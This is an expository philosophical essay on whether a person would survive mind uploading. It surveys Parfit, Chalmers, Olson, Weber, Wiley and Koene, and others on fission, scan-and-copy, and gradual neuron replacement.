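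Parfit answers the objection that a mind cannot divide by pointing to surgery for severe epilepsy, in which surgeons cut the fibres that connect the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere sees half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, so psychologists could put a different question to each hemisphere and get two different written answers. Parfit then imagines dividing his own mind for ten minutes in a physics exam, trying a different method with each hand, and reuniting it. He would remember doing both calculations, and remember being unaware, during each one, of doing the other. It would be strange to insist that two people had lived for ten minutes and vanished. Parfit thinks that "one person with a divided mind" and "one person with two minds" are two descriptions of the same outcome. Uploads that could copy and merge themselves, as Moravec expected, might find such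 divisions ordinary.

### Persons as types

Walker tries to keep the claim that identity survives copying. He uses the distinction between types and tokens, which the philosopher Charles Peirce illustrated by counting words. A page may contain the word "the" twenty times, although English has only one word "the", so the page contains twenty tokens of a single type. Likewise, two readers with different copies of *Hamlet* are reading the same play.

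Walker thinks people have both token and type identity. A token person lasts as long as a particular body does, as defenders of the biological view claim, while a type person lasts as long as something has that person's psychology. If a scan destroys a man and technicians make a thousand replicas of him, the token has ended and the type has a thousand new tokens.

Suppose technicians scan a woman without harming her and start running an upload of her. On Walker's account, the woman who gets up from the scanner is the same type and the same token as before, while the upload is only the same type. She therefore has more claim to be the original than the upload. If her brain dies the following week, the token is lost, but the type continues in the upload. Walker accepts that this is a real loss but thinks it could be worth bearing for a much longer life and a greatly enhanced mind.

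The comparison with *Hamlet* works best at the moment of copying. Faithful copies of the play keep the same words, but a person's memories and opinions change daily, so two uploads of one woman will soon differ. Walker treats a man as the same type he was a month earlier, so a type must allow for some change. He then has to explain how much, and the obvious answer is as much as psychological continuity allows. In that case, Walker would need Parfit's theory to complete his own. His theory also doesn't resolve a selfish person's main worry, because she may care very much which token she is.

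### Branching identity

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, propose that a mind can split into several descendants "of equal primacy". For the details they refer readers to Wiley's book and to Michael Cerullo, whose theory is called branching identity. On this view, if technicians scan a woman and her brain lives on, her consciousness continues in both her body and the upload, and neither is the copy. If the body dies a week later, one branch of her life ends while the other continues in the upload.

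This proposal has the advantage that the woman's survival in the computer does not depend on what becomes of her brain. But, as Weir points out, it conflicts with the basic principle that if two things are really one thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other. A week after the scan, the woman is in a taxi and the upload is not. A defender of branching would have to give up that principle to say that they are the same particular thing. The alternative is to treat persons as types, which Weir also finds counterintuitive.

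Wiley and Koene could answer that descendants need not be identical to their ancestor or to each other. That seems to be the best reading of their view, which would then differ very little from Parfit's. On both views, the woman has two successors, each has what matters, and neither is strictly identical to her.

Their view adds that the branches are equal, which would have practical consequences. Chalmers observes that if survival is what matters, it is awkward to say whether an upload has the same rights as the biological person when both survive. If the two are equal, the upload has as good a claim to the woman's house and marriage as the biological woman does. Walker's account supports the ordinary judgement that the house belongs to the one with the body. Parfit's view does not settle the matter, but people who accepted it could agree before the scan on who would get what.

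### Weir's dilemma

If Parfit is right that identity doesn't matter, uploading may lose much of its appeal. Weir uses this possibility to pose a dilemma for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limitations. They usually want to become posthuman to escape death and enjoy a far better life. These benefits give a particular person a reason to become posthuman only if she has a great deal to gain from being the one who enjoys them. Weir agrees with Parfit that such concern for oneself makes sense only on the intuitive view of identity, on which there is a deep and definite fact about whether a future person is you.

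When transhumanists explain why uploading would work, however, they appeal to the opposite view. Kurzweil, for example, describes himself as "principally a pattern that persists in time". Parfit (1982) calls this kind of view the Complex View and compares the identity of persons with that of ships and nations. There may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066 as before, and nobody's life depends on the answer. Weir accuses transhumanists of "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch" for using one view to make the posthuman future attractive and an incompatible one to make it seem attainable.

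One reply comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who thinks that Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. If a lover of cubes learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces, she should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Similarly, people who learn that identity is continuity without branching should start to value continuity without branching. Weir answers with the example of someone who prizes amethyst for its magical power to prevent drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she may reasonably lose interest in it.

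Which comparison fits depends on why people valued survival. If a woman wants to live because she thinks she has an indivisible soul, learning that she has none could change her mind. If she wants to see her grandchildren grow up and finish what she has started, psychological continuity might give her most of what she wants. Weir shows that the value of identity need not carry over to continuity, but doesn't show that it never should.

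The philosopher Mark Johnston accepts that identity does not matter in bizarre cases such as fission, but denies that this conclusion extends to ordinary life. Weir replies that uploading is a bizarre case. This reply works against someone who wants to exist in many copies, but less well against someone who would only ever run one upload, because nothing branches in her case and she can claim to be identical to the upload on the wide reading.

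David Lewis tried to remove the conflict between identity and what matters. On his account, if a woman will have two uploads, two people have shared her body and thoughts all along, and both survive. Parfit's answer, as Weir retells it, is to suppose that the uploads run on Computers 1 and 2, and that someone then destroys Computer 2. The person who ended up there has died, although someone psychologically continuous with her still exists on Computer 1. She can only want someone continuous with her to live on, which is not the same as wanting to survive. Lewis conceded the point. Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* also rejects Lewis's account and uses types and tokens instead.

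Transhumanists could instead accept the intuitive view and try to show that people would survive uploading on that view too. Weir examines Chalmers's argument that a person could survive having her brain replaced one per cent at a time, and finds it inconclusive. He also doubts that a superintelligent machine could answer the question, because on the intuitive view no number of physical and psychological facts implies an answer. The machine would need a new kind of evidence, such as a way to track souls.

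Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, gives some reason to think that new evidence could bear on questions of identity. Before the discovery of DNA, someone might have argued that when a mother had several lovers, there was no fact about who the father was beyond who accepted the role. Genetics later supplied a fact that many people care about, and a science of consciousness might do the same for identity. But Kent warns that such a discovery could also count against uploads, for instance by showing that a person can have only one true successor. The possibility of such a discovery is no reason to expect uploading to work.

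The remaining reply is to stop promising people that they will survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written that it might be satisfactory if "some parts or aspects of ourselves survive and flourish". Weir accepts that this position is coherent but thinks few people will want it. He is unsettled by the idea of leaving behind digital replicas that are not really him, and would rather live on through his children and his philosophy articles.

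But on Parfit's view, nobody has the deeper kind of survival that Weir finds missing in the replicas. Psychological connections and continuity are all that matters in the relation between Weir tonight and Weir tomorrow. If they are a poor reason to upload, they are an equally poor reason to look forward to next week. A woman who saves for her old age because of these relations has the same kind of reason to want an upload that would preserve them. The dilemma does show that transhumanists who rely on Parfit cannot also describe death as an immense tragedy, and that they should be less willing to sacrifice other things to avoid it, but it doesn't show that uploading is worse than carrying on as before.

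Weir also argues that anyone who values the continuities should prefer enhancements that change her as little as possible. That is too strong, because people knowingly give up some of their connections with their present selves when they move abroad or have children, and many are glad they did. But the argument does raise a serious problem for someone who wants to upload in order to become superintelligent, since the changes that would make her the machines' equal could also destroy the connections that gave her a reason to upload.

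## The view that the upload is someone else

On the psychological view, people who upload either survive or get something about as good. Chalmers calls those who disagree pessimists. They can accept that the upload would be conscious and have all of the person's memories. Wiley and Koene, who reject the pessimistic view, summarise it as the claim that uploading creates a new identity, leaves the person from the biological brain "behind", and so amounts to that person's death.

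### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers gives the pessimists a short argument. Suppose that yesterday technicians uploaded a man called Dave without harming his brain. Two conscious beings now remember Dave's life. BioDave has Dave's body, and DigiDave runs on a computer. BioDave will naturally regard himself as the original and go home to Dave's house and friends. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it would be odd to say that he has a right to the house. The obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not. The argument then runs:

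1. If the brain survives the uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the brain is destroyed either.
3. So DigiDave is not Dave when the brain is destroyed.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that DigiDave is Dave. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and Dave cannot be identical to both, just as Weir's woman cannot be identical to both of her uploads.

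An essay from Carboncopies, the organisation that Koene founded, objects to how people reach the first premise. The upload will be as sure that the procedure worked as the biological survivor is that it failed, yet people let the survivor's judgement overrule the upload's. The complaint is fair, since neither man's conviction is evidence of who he is. But it shows only that their claims are equal, and they still cannot both be Dave. The complaint therefore leads to the fission reply, on which Dave has what matters in both successors although he is identical to neither. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best answer. It lets the optimist accept the whole argument but deny that its conclusion is bad news.

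The case for the second premise is clearest when the decision to destroy the brain comes late. Suppose the technicians finish scanning at noon and send the data to another city, where a computer will start running DigiDave at one o'clock. At half past twelve, someone tosses a coin and destroys the brain if it lands heads. Everything that happens between the scanner and the computer is the same either way. If DigiDave is Dave after heads and a stranger after tails, the difference depends entirely on whether the brain was destroyed, which never affected DigiDave.

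### The closest continuer

The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory implies that the second premise is false. On this theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, if the relation is close enough. BioDave has Dave's body as well as his psychology, so BioDave is the closest continuer while he is alive. If the brain is gone, DigiDave is the closest continuer and is therefore Dave.

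The closest-continuer theory improves on Parfit's rule that a person does not survive if he branches. Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that on Parfit's rule a harmless brain scan would be fatal if anyone used the data to run an upload. If Martians scanned Olson as he wrote and ran an upload from the data, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with his body and memories would finish it. The closest-continuer theory avoids this result because the man with the body is always a closer continuer than the upload.

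Olson asks why the body should count at all. If Dave can survive in a computer without any of his old matter, it seems arbitrary for matter to count only when there are two candidates. A closest-continuer theorist can answer that matter may break a tie without being required for survival. An employer may prefer the more experienced of two applicants and still hire the other if she is the only applicant.

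A more serious objection, which also applies to Parfit's rule, is that Dave's survival would depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers says some people will find this unacceptable. Many facts about a person do depend on other people. A princess, for example, may become queen only because her elder brother has died. But she exists whether or not she is queen, while Dave's existence is supposed to depend on the coin toss. The theorist could reply that DigiDave exists either way, and that the toss affects only whether he counts as Dave. That is easier to believe, but Dave would then have little reason to care how the coin lands, as long as DigiDave wakes up.

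The theory also has trouble with timing. Suppose DigiDave starts running on Monday and BioDave dies on Friday. DigiDave is not Dave on Monday, because BioDave is a closer continuer. If DigiDave is the same person on Saturday as he was on Monday, he is still not Dave, even though no closer continuer remains. The theorist can accept this and say that Dave died on Friday. But then a clinic saves its patient if it destroys his brain a second before starting the upload, and kills him if it does so a second after.

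The second premise is therefore hard to give up, and people who care about strict identity have good reason to worry about the argument. The argument does not explain what DigiDave lacks, but pessimists have several explanations.

### A break in a person's path

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue in "The Metaphysics of Uploading" (2012) that destructive uploading would require a person to move in a way that objects do not. Someone who flies from Australia to the United States passes through the places in between. If a clinic in Australia destroyed her brain and a computer in the United States started her upload a moment later, she would have reached the United States without crossing the Pacific, since only her data would have crossed it and data are not a person.

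Chalmers replies that some objects do behave like this. One can imagine that Yale University moved to New Haven the moment somebody issued a decree, or that it was nowhere for a while. A technician can move a database by copying it to another machine and deleting the first copy. Corabi and Schneider could say that people are more fundamental than universities, but they want their argument to work for materialists, who don't think people are fundamental.

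The comparison with Yale is not very reassuring, though. A decree can move a university because its location depends largely on what its members agree to do. In this respect a person seems more like a stone, which no decree could move.

Another reply is an argument about distance by Wiley and Koene, which Weber reports in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. When neurons are replaced inside the skull, each artificial neuron sits a few microns from where the original was. If that displacement is harmless, it would be strange for survival to fail at some particular distance, such as 93.264 centimetres. This is a good reason to think that distance doesn't matter. But Corabi and Schneider object that part of the path is missing, which can be true however short the path is.

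Wiley, writing alone, argues that a person's stream of consciousness can stop completely. He proposes that identity depends on a person's current memories and doesn't require psychological continuity over time. However, a patient whose consciousness stops during an operation still has a brain, so she may have continued to exist throughout. Wiley's proposal also seems too broad, because an accidental duplicate of Dave on another planet would count as Dave if it had the same memories.

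Olson says he cannot follow Corabi and Schneider's argument that material things cannot have gaps in their existence. He suspects that if such gaps are impossible, it is because a thing has to cause its own continued existence, which philosophers call immanent causation. A rock, for example, is round today largely because it was round yesterday. Weber gives the example of a statue by Michelangelo that has crumbled over the centuries. If someone gathered all the original matter and arranged it exactly as before, the result would be a replica, because the original statue would have done too little to cause it.

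In scan-and-copy uploading, a scanner and a computer do much of what Dave's brain would otherwise have done for itself. Defenders of uploading can answer that Dave's memories still cause DigiDave's, just as they would have caused BioDave's. Whether that counts as Dave keeping himself in existence depends on what kind of thing Dave is.

### The organism stays behind

Olson thinks that Dave is a material thing, since people can see and touch him. His argument has three steps:

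1. People are made entirely of matter.
2. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as living bodies do, but it cannot survive losing all of it at once.
3. In scan-and-copy uploading, none of the person's matter becomes part of what runs in the computer.

It follows that no person can get into a computer this way, just as nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph.

If people are organisms, as they appear to be, uploading cannot move them into a computer. A scan may leave an organism unharmed, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it does not turn the organism into information that travels down a wire. Every human organism was also once an embryo, which is not true of any computer. The same conclusion follows if people are brains, because a brain is also a lump of tissue that stays where it is. Olson adds that no organism or brain can be uploaded, so if you could be, you could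 not be an organism or a brain even now.

Walker's comparison of uploading to moving between human bodies may hold if the move is made by scanning. But the case that persuades most people is a brain transplant, which physically moves a large part of the patient into the other body. People who reject Olson's view because of brain transplants could therefore still agree with him about uploads.

Some defenders of uploading deny the first step. Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Dennett have described a person as a kind of pattern or organization. Olson replies that a pattern, like a colour, is something many objects can share, and that it cannot itself change. If you move the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs go from having one pattern to having another, but neither pattern changes. People do change, for example when they fall asleep or wake up, so they cannot be patterns.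 They may be things that have patterns, but organisms have patterns too.

Others deny the second step. They suggest that a body may make up a person as clay makes up a statue, and that a computer could later make up the same person. Olson objects that they only assert that people can survive a complete change of matter, without explaining how.

He thinks the best defence is that objects have parts in time as well as in space. On this view, Dave's adolescence is a part of him, much as his nose is. Any collection of such parts makes up an object, so there is a material object that consists of Dave until the scan and DigiDave after it, and this object gets into the computer. But the view also implies that there is an object that consists of Olson until midnight and of you from then on. If someone were going to shoot Olson at dawn, it would not comfort him that this object would survive.

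The defender of uploading needs to show that Dave and DigiDave are parts of one person, whereas Olson and you are not. Olson suggests that two stages belong to the same person only if the earlier one has a selfish reason to care about the later. He tests this with a story in which kidnappers will scan his brain without damaging it, run an upload, and then torture either the upload or the man with his body, whichever he chooses. If uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the upload. He thinks if he were completely selfish, he might not care about the upload at all.

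Olson admits that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest. His test also leaves the human being alive. Suppose instead that the kidnappers will destroy his brain and then torture the upload unless he pays them now. It is much less obvious that a selfish man would keep his money. To reach the same verdict, Olson has to assume that his reasons for caring about the upload cannot depend on whether anyone else survives. He says he knows of no philosopher who has held otherwise. But the second premise about DigiDave rests on the same sort of assumption, so the test does not give the pessimist independent support for that premise.

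### Copying information

Goldwater argues that people misunderstand mind uploading the way he misunderstood his father's fax machine as a child. He wondered how a sheet of paper could travel down a telephone line to another house, and why the sheet was still there after being sent. The machine could send only information, so it scanned the sheet and sent instructions for printing a similar one. Uploading a video works the same way, which is why the video is still on the phone.

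If uploading a person is the same kind of process, she can be uploaded only if she is information. Goldwater therefore thinks she would have to be an abstract object, like a novel, which can have many copies. A good scan is enough to preserve a novel, but even a perfect copy of a painting is not the original. Most people would regard a duplicate of themselves as an impostor, so they seem to think that people are like paintings.

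Goldwater adds that Locke's story of the prince and the cobbler gives little support to the idea that a person survives uploading, because the prince's soul carries his memories into the cobbler's body, whereas a scanner sends only the content of memories.

One could object to Goldwater that a letter is a material thing made of the paper it appears on, and that faxing moves it onto new paper. He answers that the letter would then be in two places at once. It would also have been made of paper, then of an electrical signal, then of paper again, and material things do not behave that way.

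Another way is to accept that people are abstract objects. Goldwater does not defend this position, but he thinks it can meet Olson's complaint that abstract objects never change or do anything. A novel is an abstract object, and authors revise novels, not just particular copies of them. An abstract person could also act through her body, as believers in souls say a soul does. But a novel is revised by its author, whereas a person who changes her mind has to do it herself.

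A defender of psychological continuity has a better reply, which is that the person doesn't need to be sent anywhere because, on Parfit's wide reading, she can continue through a reliable copy. Goldwater would call that copy a clone, but the fact that faxing and uploading both copy information doesn't settle whether Goldwater or the defender is right. Goldwater does show that anyone who expects to be sent down a cable misunderstands the procedure.

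Olson makes the pessimist's worry more vivid with an example. Two societies of admirers each have a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica of him, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract foreign visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so there seems to be no difference between reviving him and making a replica. Someone who believes that people have parts in time can accept this and say that which description we choose depends on how we use the word "person". Anyone who thinks there is a deep difference between the original and a replica will find that answer hard to accept.

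Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, gives a different reason for doubting that a mind is like a story. A story needs a reader. If two people read the same novel at the same pace, so absorbed that neither has any other thought, their minds have the same contents for a while, but there are still two readers. Hauskeller concludes that a mind belongs to a self, and that two selves could have exactly similar minds. Only information can be copied, and in his view the self is not information, so he thinks it very likely that copying would end the self.

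He considers the reply that being a self is a quality that is the same in every mind, so the two readers are one self. He says nobody would then need to upload, because everyone already lives on in everyone else. Danaher (2013), in *Can we upload our minds?*, doubts that anyone could ever know who is right, but he would not bet on surviving as a copy.

A simpler reply, which can also be made to Chalmers's twin example, is that DigiDave's memories come from Dave's, whereas neither reader's thoughts come from the other's. Hauskeller also needs to say what the self is. He writes that he is still there when he is completely unconscious, breathing and with blood in his veins. If that is what a self is, his argument depends on something close to Olson's view.

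Hauskeller also accuses believers in uploading of treating the mind as separable from the body, as Descartes did. According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, makes the same charge and says this view is inconsistent with materialism. The charge is fair against anyone who thinks of the mind as a separate thing that moves from the brain to a computer. Parfit's followers can avoid it because they don't believe such a thing exists.

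Goldwater credits Massimo Pigliucci with an objection similar to his own, that Chalmers uses the word "uploading" for two quite different processes. One is replacing the parts of a brain, and the other is sending information from the brain to a separate machine. Even if people could survive the first, that would be no evidence that they could survive the second.

### Teletransportation and computers

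Most of these arguments would count equally against a teletransporter that builds the traveller's body out of new matter. The machine could leave the original alive, producing two flesh-and-blood Daves in place of BioDave and DigiDave. The traveller would skip the places in between, as Corabi and Schneider object, and would arrive with none of his old matter. Olson applies his points about matter and replicas to the transporter in *Star Trek*, and Goldwater says that what Parfit calls teletransportation is really faxing. Hauskeller's two readers are both human. So anyone who believes that the traveller survives, as many philosophers do, must already think that these arguments fail.

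A few objections apply to uploading but not to teletransportation. A teletransporter delivers a living human being, even if it is not the one who left. Someone could therefore hold that people are organisms, reject Olson's rule about matter, and accept that a person survives teletransportation but not uploading. Chalmers also notes that teletransportation preserves the brain's physical organization, while uploading preserves only its functional organization in a different material. That leaves room to doubt that the upload is conscious at all.

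Olson also argues that if the right program could make a computer conscious, uploading Dave would seem to produce two people, Dave and the newly conscious machine. Both would remember Dave's life, and neither could tell which one he was. Olson finds this absurd and concludes that believers in uploading must say that a computer is never conscious itself, and at best houses someone who is.

Hauskeller's last objection also concerns the loss of a body. People love one another partly for the way they hold a knife or sip their tea, and he expects an upload to be at best a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". A good robot body might restore much of what was lost. The objection is about how good an upload's life would be, so it would matter even if the upload were the original person.

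### Who would take part

If the pessimists are right, a woman who pays for destructive uploading dies in the scanner. Her upload may think as fast as any machine and help decide what a superintelligent system does. It will remember signing the contract and may be delighted with the result. But she will have no part in its thinking or its choices.

If uploading were nondestructive, she could live to see her upload succeed. She would still be inferior to the machines, but she would have an influential friend among them who began with her values and remembered her childhood. Like a mother whose daughter has joined the government, she might have some influence but no direct say in decisions. How long the friendship lasted would depend on how much the upload changed.

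She might be content with that if she wanted superintelligent systems to start from human values. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us into a computer. But a customer who accepted the pessimistic view and wanted to go on living would need a scan that left her brain intact, which the first clinics probably could not offer.

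## The view that only gradual replacement preserves the person

Someone who expects a destructive brain scan to kill them may still hope to survive uploading if surgeons replace their neurons one at a time. Weber calls this attitude selective optimism. He quotes Olson as doubting whether anyone holds it, but Chalmers comes close. Chalmers would hesitate to have his brain destroyed and scanned, yet he would happily upload gradually rather than stay in an increasingly slow biological body.

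### A hundred months

Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits every month. Each circuit does exactly what the old tissue did, and he assumes that Dave's consciousness does not fade along the way. If Dave-1 is the man who exists after one month and Dave-2 the man after two, Dave-100 has no biological brain left. The argument is short:

1. In every month, the man at the end is the same person as the man at the beginning.
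2. If that is true of every month, Dave-100 is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave-100 is Dave.

The second premise relies only on the transitivity of identity. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore seems to have to name a month in which Dave dies. Whichever month she picks, Chalmers can divide the replacement into smaller steps, down to a single neuron. She would then have to say that replacing one neuron with a perfect substitute killed Dave. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so on her view any of us might have died from losing one without noticing.

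Chalmers admits that this looks like a slippery slope. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. An opponent could say that in some months there is no fact about whether the man is Dave, or could set identity aside and say that survival comes in degrees. On the second view, each Dave would survive almost completely as the next but less and less as later ones, so the procedure would kill the original slowly. Chalmers replies that this gives no reason to think that Dave is dying rather than living throughout. The matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so if gradual replacement is a slow death, perhaps growing older is too.

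The comparison with growing older supports the argument less than it seems to, because a living brain replaces its matter with more of the same kind. A garden that gains one paving stone a month eventually becomes a car park, even though nobody can name the month when it does. A defender of the biological view can say that Dave's brain likewise becomes something else, even if no single replacement marks the change. The argument from gradual replacement will mainly persuade people who already doubt that living tissue matters.

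Chalmers also predicts that most people would come to regard gradual uploading as survival, because their friends and relatives would go through it and report that everything seemed the same. He is probably right, but these reports, like an upload's own assurance that it has survived, would show only that the circuits worked.

### An unbroken stream

The case is stronger if Dave remains conscious during the operation. Chalmers then argues in four steps:

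1. Replacing a neuron or a small group of neurons does not interrupt consciousness, so Dave's consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next.
2. If it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout the process.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives.

He finds all four steps uncomfortable to deny. Suppose Dave listens to an opera while the devices work through his brain. It is hard to believe that the man who hears the last act is not the man who heard the overture, when the experience of the music was never interrupted. This argument is better than the one about months because it gives a positive reason to think Dave survives, rather than relying only on an opponent's difficulty in saying when he dies.

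### Speeding up the replacement

Chalmers sees no difference in principle between replacing Dave's brain over years and replacing it over hours, so if Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should survive the faster process too. Minutes do not seem very different from hours, or seconds from minutes. At the limit, a machine would replace the whole brain at once. If Dave survives that too, the argument for gradual uploading also supports instant destructive uploading, which is very close to scan-and-copy.

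A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even a gradual procedure lasting 100 months would require surgeons to replace more than 300 every second. Wiley and Koene calculate that a procedure lasting 100 days would need 10,000 replacements per second, and one lasting a day would need a million. Chalmers concedes that at some speed the machine would replace such large pieces of the brain from one moment to the next that the case for an unbroken stream of consciousness would be weaker.

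The speeding-up argument is weaker than the similar argument about months. Dave-50 turns into Dave-51, so if each man is the same person as the one before, the last is the same person as the first. An hour-long operation does not turn into a minute-long one. The two are alternatives, connected only because the difference between them seems too small to matter, and many small differences can add up to a large one. A man who drinks a litre of whisky over a month will probably be fine, while one who drinks it in a minute may die, although nobody could name the exact speed at which drinking it becomes fatal.

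### The ship of Theseus

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that gradual replacement has intermediate stages, which instant replacement lacks, and that these help to pass identity along. On this view, Dave-50, whose brain is half tissue and half silicon, connects the man who entered the clinic with the man who leaves.

The traditional illustration is the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one over many years. Most people say it is still the same ship, and they would probably say so even if the work took only a few days. But an exact duplicate built from scratch would arguably be a new ship, because no partly repaired ship would link it to the original.

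Chalmers warns against relying too much on this comparison. Whether the repaired ship is "the same" seems to depend partly on how we choose to use the word, but whether Dave survives seems to be more than a question about words.

The ship also raises a difficulty for gradual uploading. If the carpenters keep the old planks and reassemble them in another dock, two ships have a claim to be the original. Surgeons could do the same with Dave if they kept his neurons alive and reassembled them in a second body. Both men would then have a claim to be Dave, the one with the silicon brain because his stream of consciousness was never broken, and the one in the second body because he has the original brain. Wiley and Koene point out that replacement inside the skull need not destroy the original neurons, so the possibility of two successors is not by itself a reason to accept gradual replacement and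 reject scan-and-copy.

### The charge of fallacy

Wiley and Koene compare three procedures that differ as little as possible. In slow replacement, microscopic devices replace the neurons a few at a time. In instant replacement, a device beside each neuron learns how that neuron behaves, and a master switch then transfers control to all the devices at once. In scan-and-copy, technicians scan the brain and use the data to build an artificial brain instead of running a program. All three procedures produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom.

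Instant replacement and scan-and-copy differ mainly in how far the new brain is from the old one, and Wiley and Koene argue that this distance is irrelevant. They add that the tiny displacements inside the skull total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres over the whole brain. This total proves little, because each displacement is still tiny, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

The remaining difference is speed. Anyone who thinks that slow replacement preserves Dave and instant replacement kills him has to say what happens at speeds in between. If there is a sharp limit, Dave might survive replacement at 10,000 neurons per second and die at 10,001. If there isn't, replacement at a medium speed would produce someone who was partly Dave and partly a new person. Wiley and Koene find this even stranger, because two brains that matched atom for atom would then contain different amounts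 of Dave. They also doubt that creating a fraction of a new person makes sense.

Wiley and Koene deny that this is just the puzzle about heaps. Everyone agrees that a large mound of sand is a heap and a single grain is not, so there must be a change somewhere between them. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends of the series differ at all. No examination of the finished brain could reveal whether the person had survived, so Wiley and Koene think the simpler theory, that speed makes no difference, should be the default.

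Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that people survive both procedures or neither. Wiley and Koene think people survive both, but Corabi and Schneider could accept the argument and keep their view that people survive neither.

### Old parts and new parts

Weber answers that speed matters to the survival of almost everything else. If a garage replaces the parts of your car as they wear out, you still have the same car. If the mechanics throw away every part one afternoon and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a new car. The two results could be identical atom for atom, so you could not find out which had happened by examining the car. But you could find out from the garage's records, so the lack of a test on the finished car is no reason to think the two cases are the same.

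Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters because it affects how far a thing causes its own continued existence. This is immanent causation, which Olson thinks lasting objects need. A new part is not integrated at first, but after working with the others for a while, it becomes one of the old parts and helps to incorporate the next replacement. The intermediate stages therefore help cause the thing's continued existence.

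Weber illustrates the idea with an object made of 100 equal parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If a mechanic replaces one part per unit, then after ten units three parts are still new, and the 97 old parts do 97 per cent of the work of producing the object's next state. If he replaces five parts per unit, the figure is 85 per cent, and at ten it is 70 per cent. At 34 parts per unit, he would replace the last original part before any new part had become old. The figure would then fall to zero, which by this measure is as bad as replacing every part at once.

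A patient would therefore want to know how long a silicon neuron takes to become an old part of her brain, but Weber does not say. If the neuron only has to fire a few times, she might survive an operation that lasts an hour. If the neuron needs a year, an operation spread over several weeks, as Weber imagines, would be as deadly as the scanner.

Weber accepts that there may be no exact speed of replacement at which a patient dies. Perhaps people completely survive above some level of immanent causation, while below it there are cases with no definite answer. Most people cannot believe this about themselves. Weber suggests that this is because they imagine their survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline experience. But that does not prove that borderline cases cannot happen. He adds that anyone who accepts the ordinary view of cars and trees must already accept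 either a sharp limit or borderline cases.

To apply this to people, Weber adds that a person survives only if the hardware that supports her mind continues to exist. This is close to Parfit's narrow reading of psychological continuity. Someone who accepts the wide reading can agree with Weber about cars and still expect to survive a scan, because she does not think survival requires keeping the same hardware.

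Weber also has to show that the silicon brain is the same piece of hardware as the organic one. If gardeners replaced the cells of an oak, one at a time, with plastic devices that did the same jobs, some people would say that the oak had turned into plastic, and others that it had died and left a very good imitation. Weber's measure would stay high throughout, so we cannot use it to decide who is right.

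He points out that even the standard biological view may favour gradual replacement. On that view, a person can lose her brain without ceasing to exist, so replacing it need not kill her, whereas scanning would destroy the whole organism. But this helps her only while the new brain stays in the old body.

### Uploading without surgery

In *Slow Continuous Mind Uploading*, a chapter in *The Mind-Technology Problem*, Gärtner and Clowes (2021) look for a gradual route to uploading that leaves the brain intact. They start from the extended mind thesis, the view that a tool can become part of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrated it with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. He always carries the notebook, finds things in it easily and trusts its contents, so it does for him what memory does for other people. If Otto used a smartphone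 instead, part of his mind would already be digital, and nobody would need to scan it.

On this view, many people are already partly uploaded. They keep their memories on their phones and use fitness trackers to stick to their plans, and an architect may hardly be able to design without her software. This kind of uploading takes decades and involves no sudden transfer. Gärtner and Clowes cautiously conclude that existing objections do not rule out surviving this way, or at least leaving behind an agent who is psychologically continuous with the original person.

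But the brain will eventually die. If it was still doing most of the thinking, its death would be the kind of large, sudden loss that gradual uploading is supposed to avoid. Otto's phone would still list his appointments, but that wouldn't preserve him. Slow continuous uploading could work only if digital systems had taken over his thinking as well as his notes. They would also have to be conscious for Otto to experience anything afterwards.

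### Brains that fall silent

People often reject scan-and-copy because it would break the stream of consciousness. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, objects that the stream often breaks anyway, as when people sleep, faint or undergo general anaesthesia, and nobody thinks a stranger wakes up afterwards. Defenders of the objection can reply that the brain remains active at such times, so something beneath consciousness continues. The brain is certainly active during sleep, and it shows some activity under anaesthesia too.

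Extreme cold provides a harder test. A few people have recovered after drowning in icy water, with body temperatures as low as 13 °C, and surgeons sometimes cool patients to protect their brains. Wiley (2023) claims in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* that neurons stop working below about 21 °C. One record-holding patient's temperature fell below 14 °C, and everyone regards her as the same woman, even though Wiley infers that none of her neurons fired for an hour.

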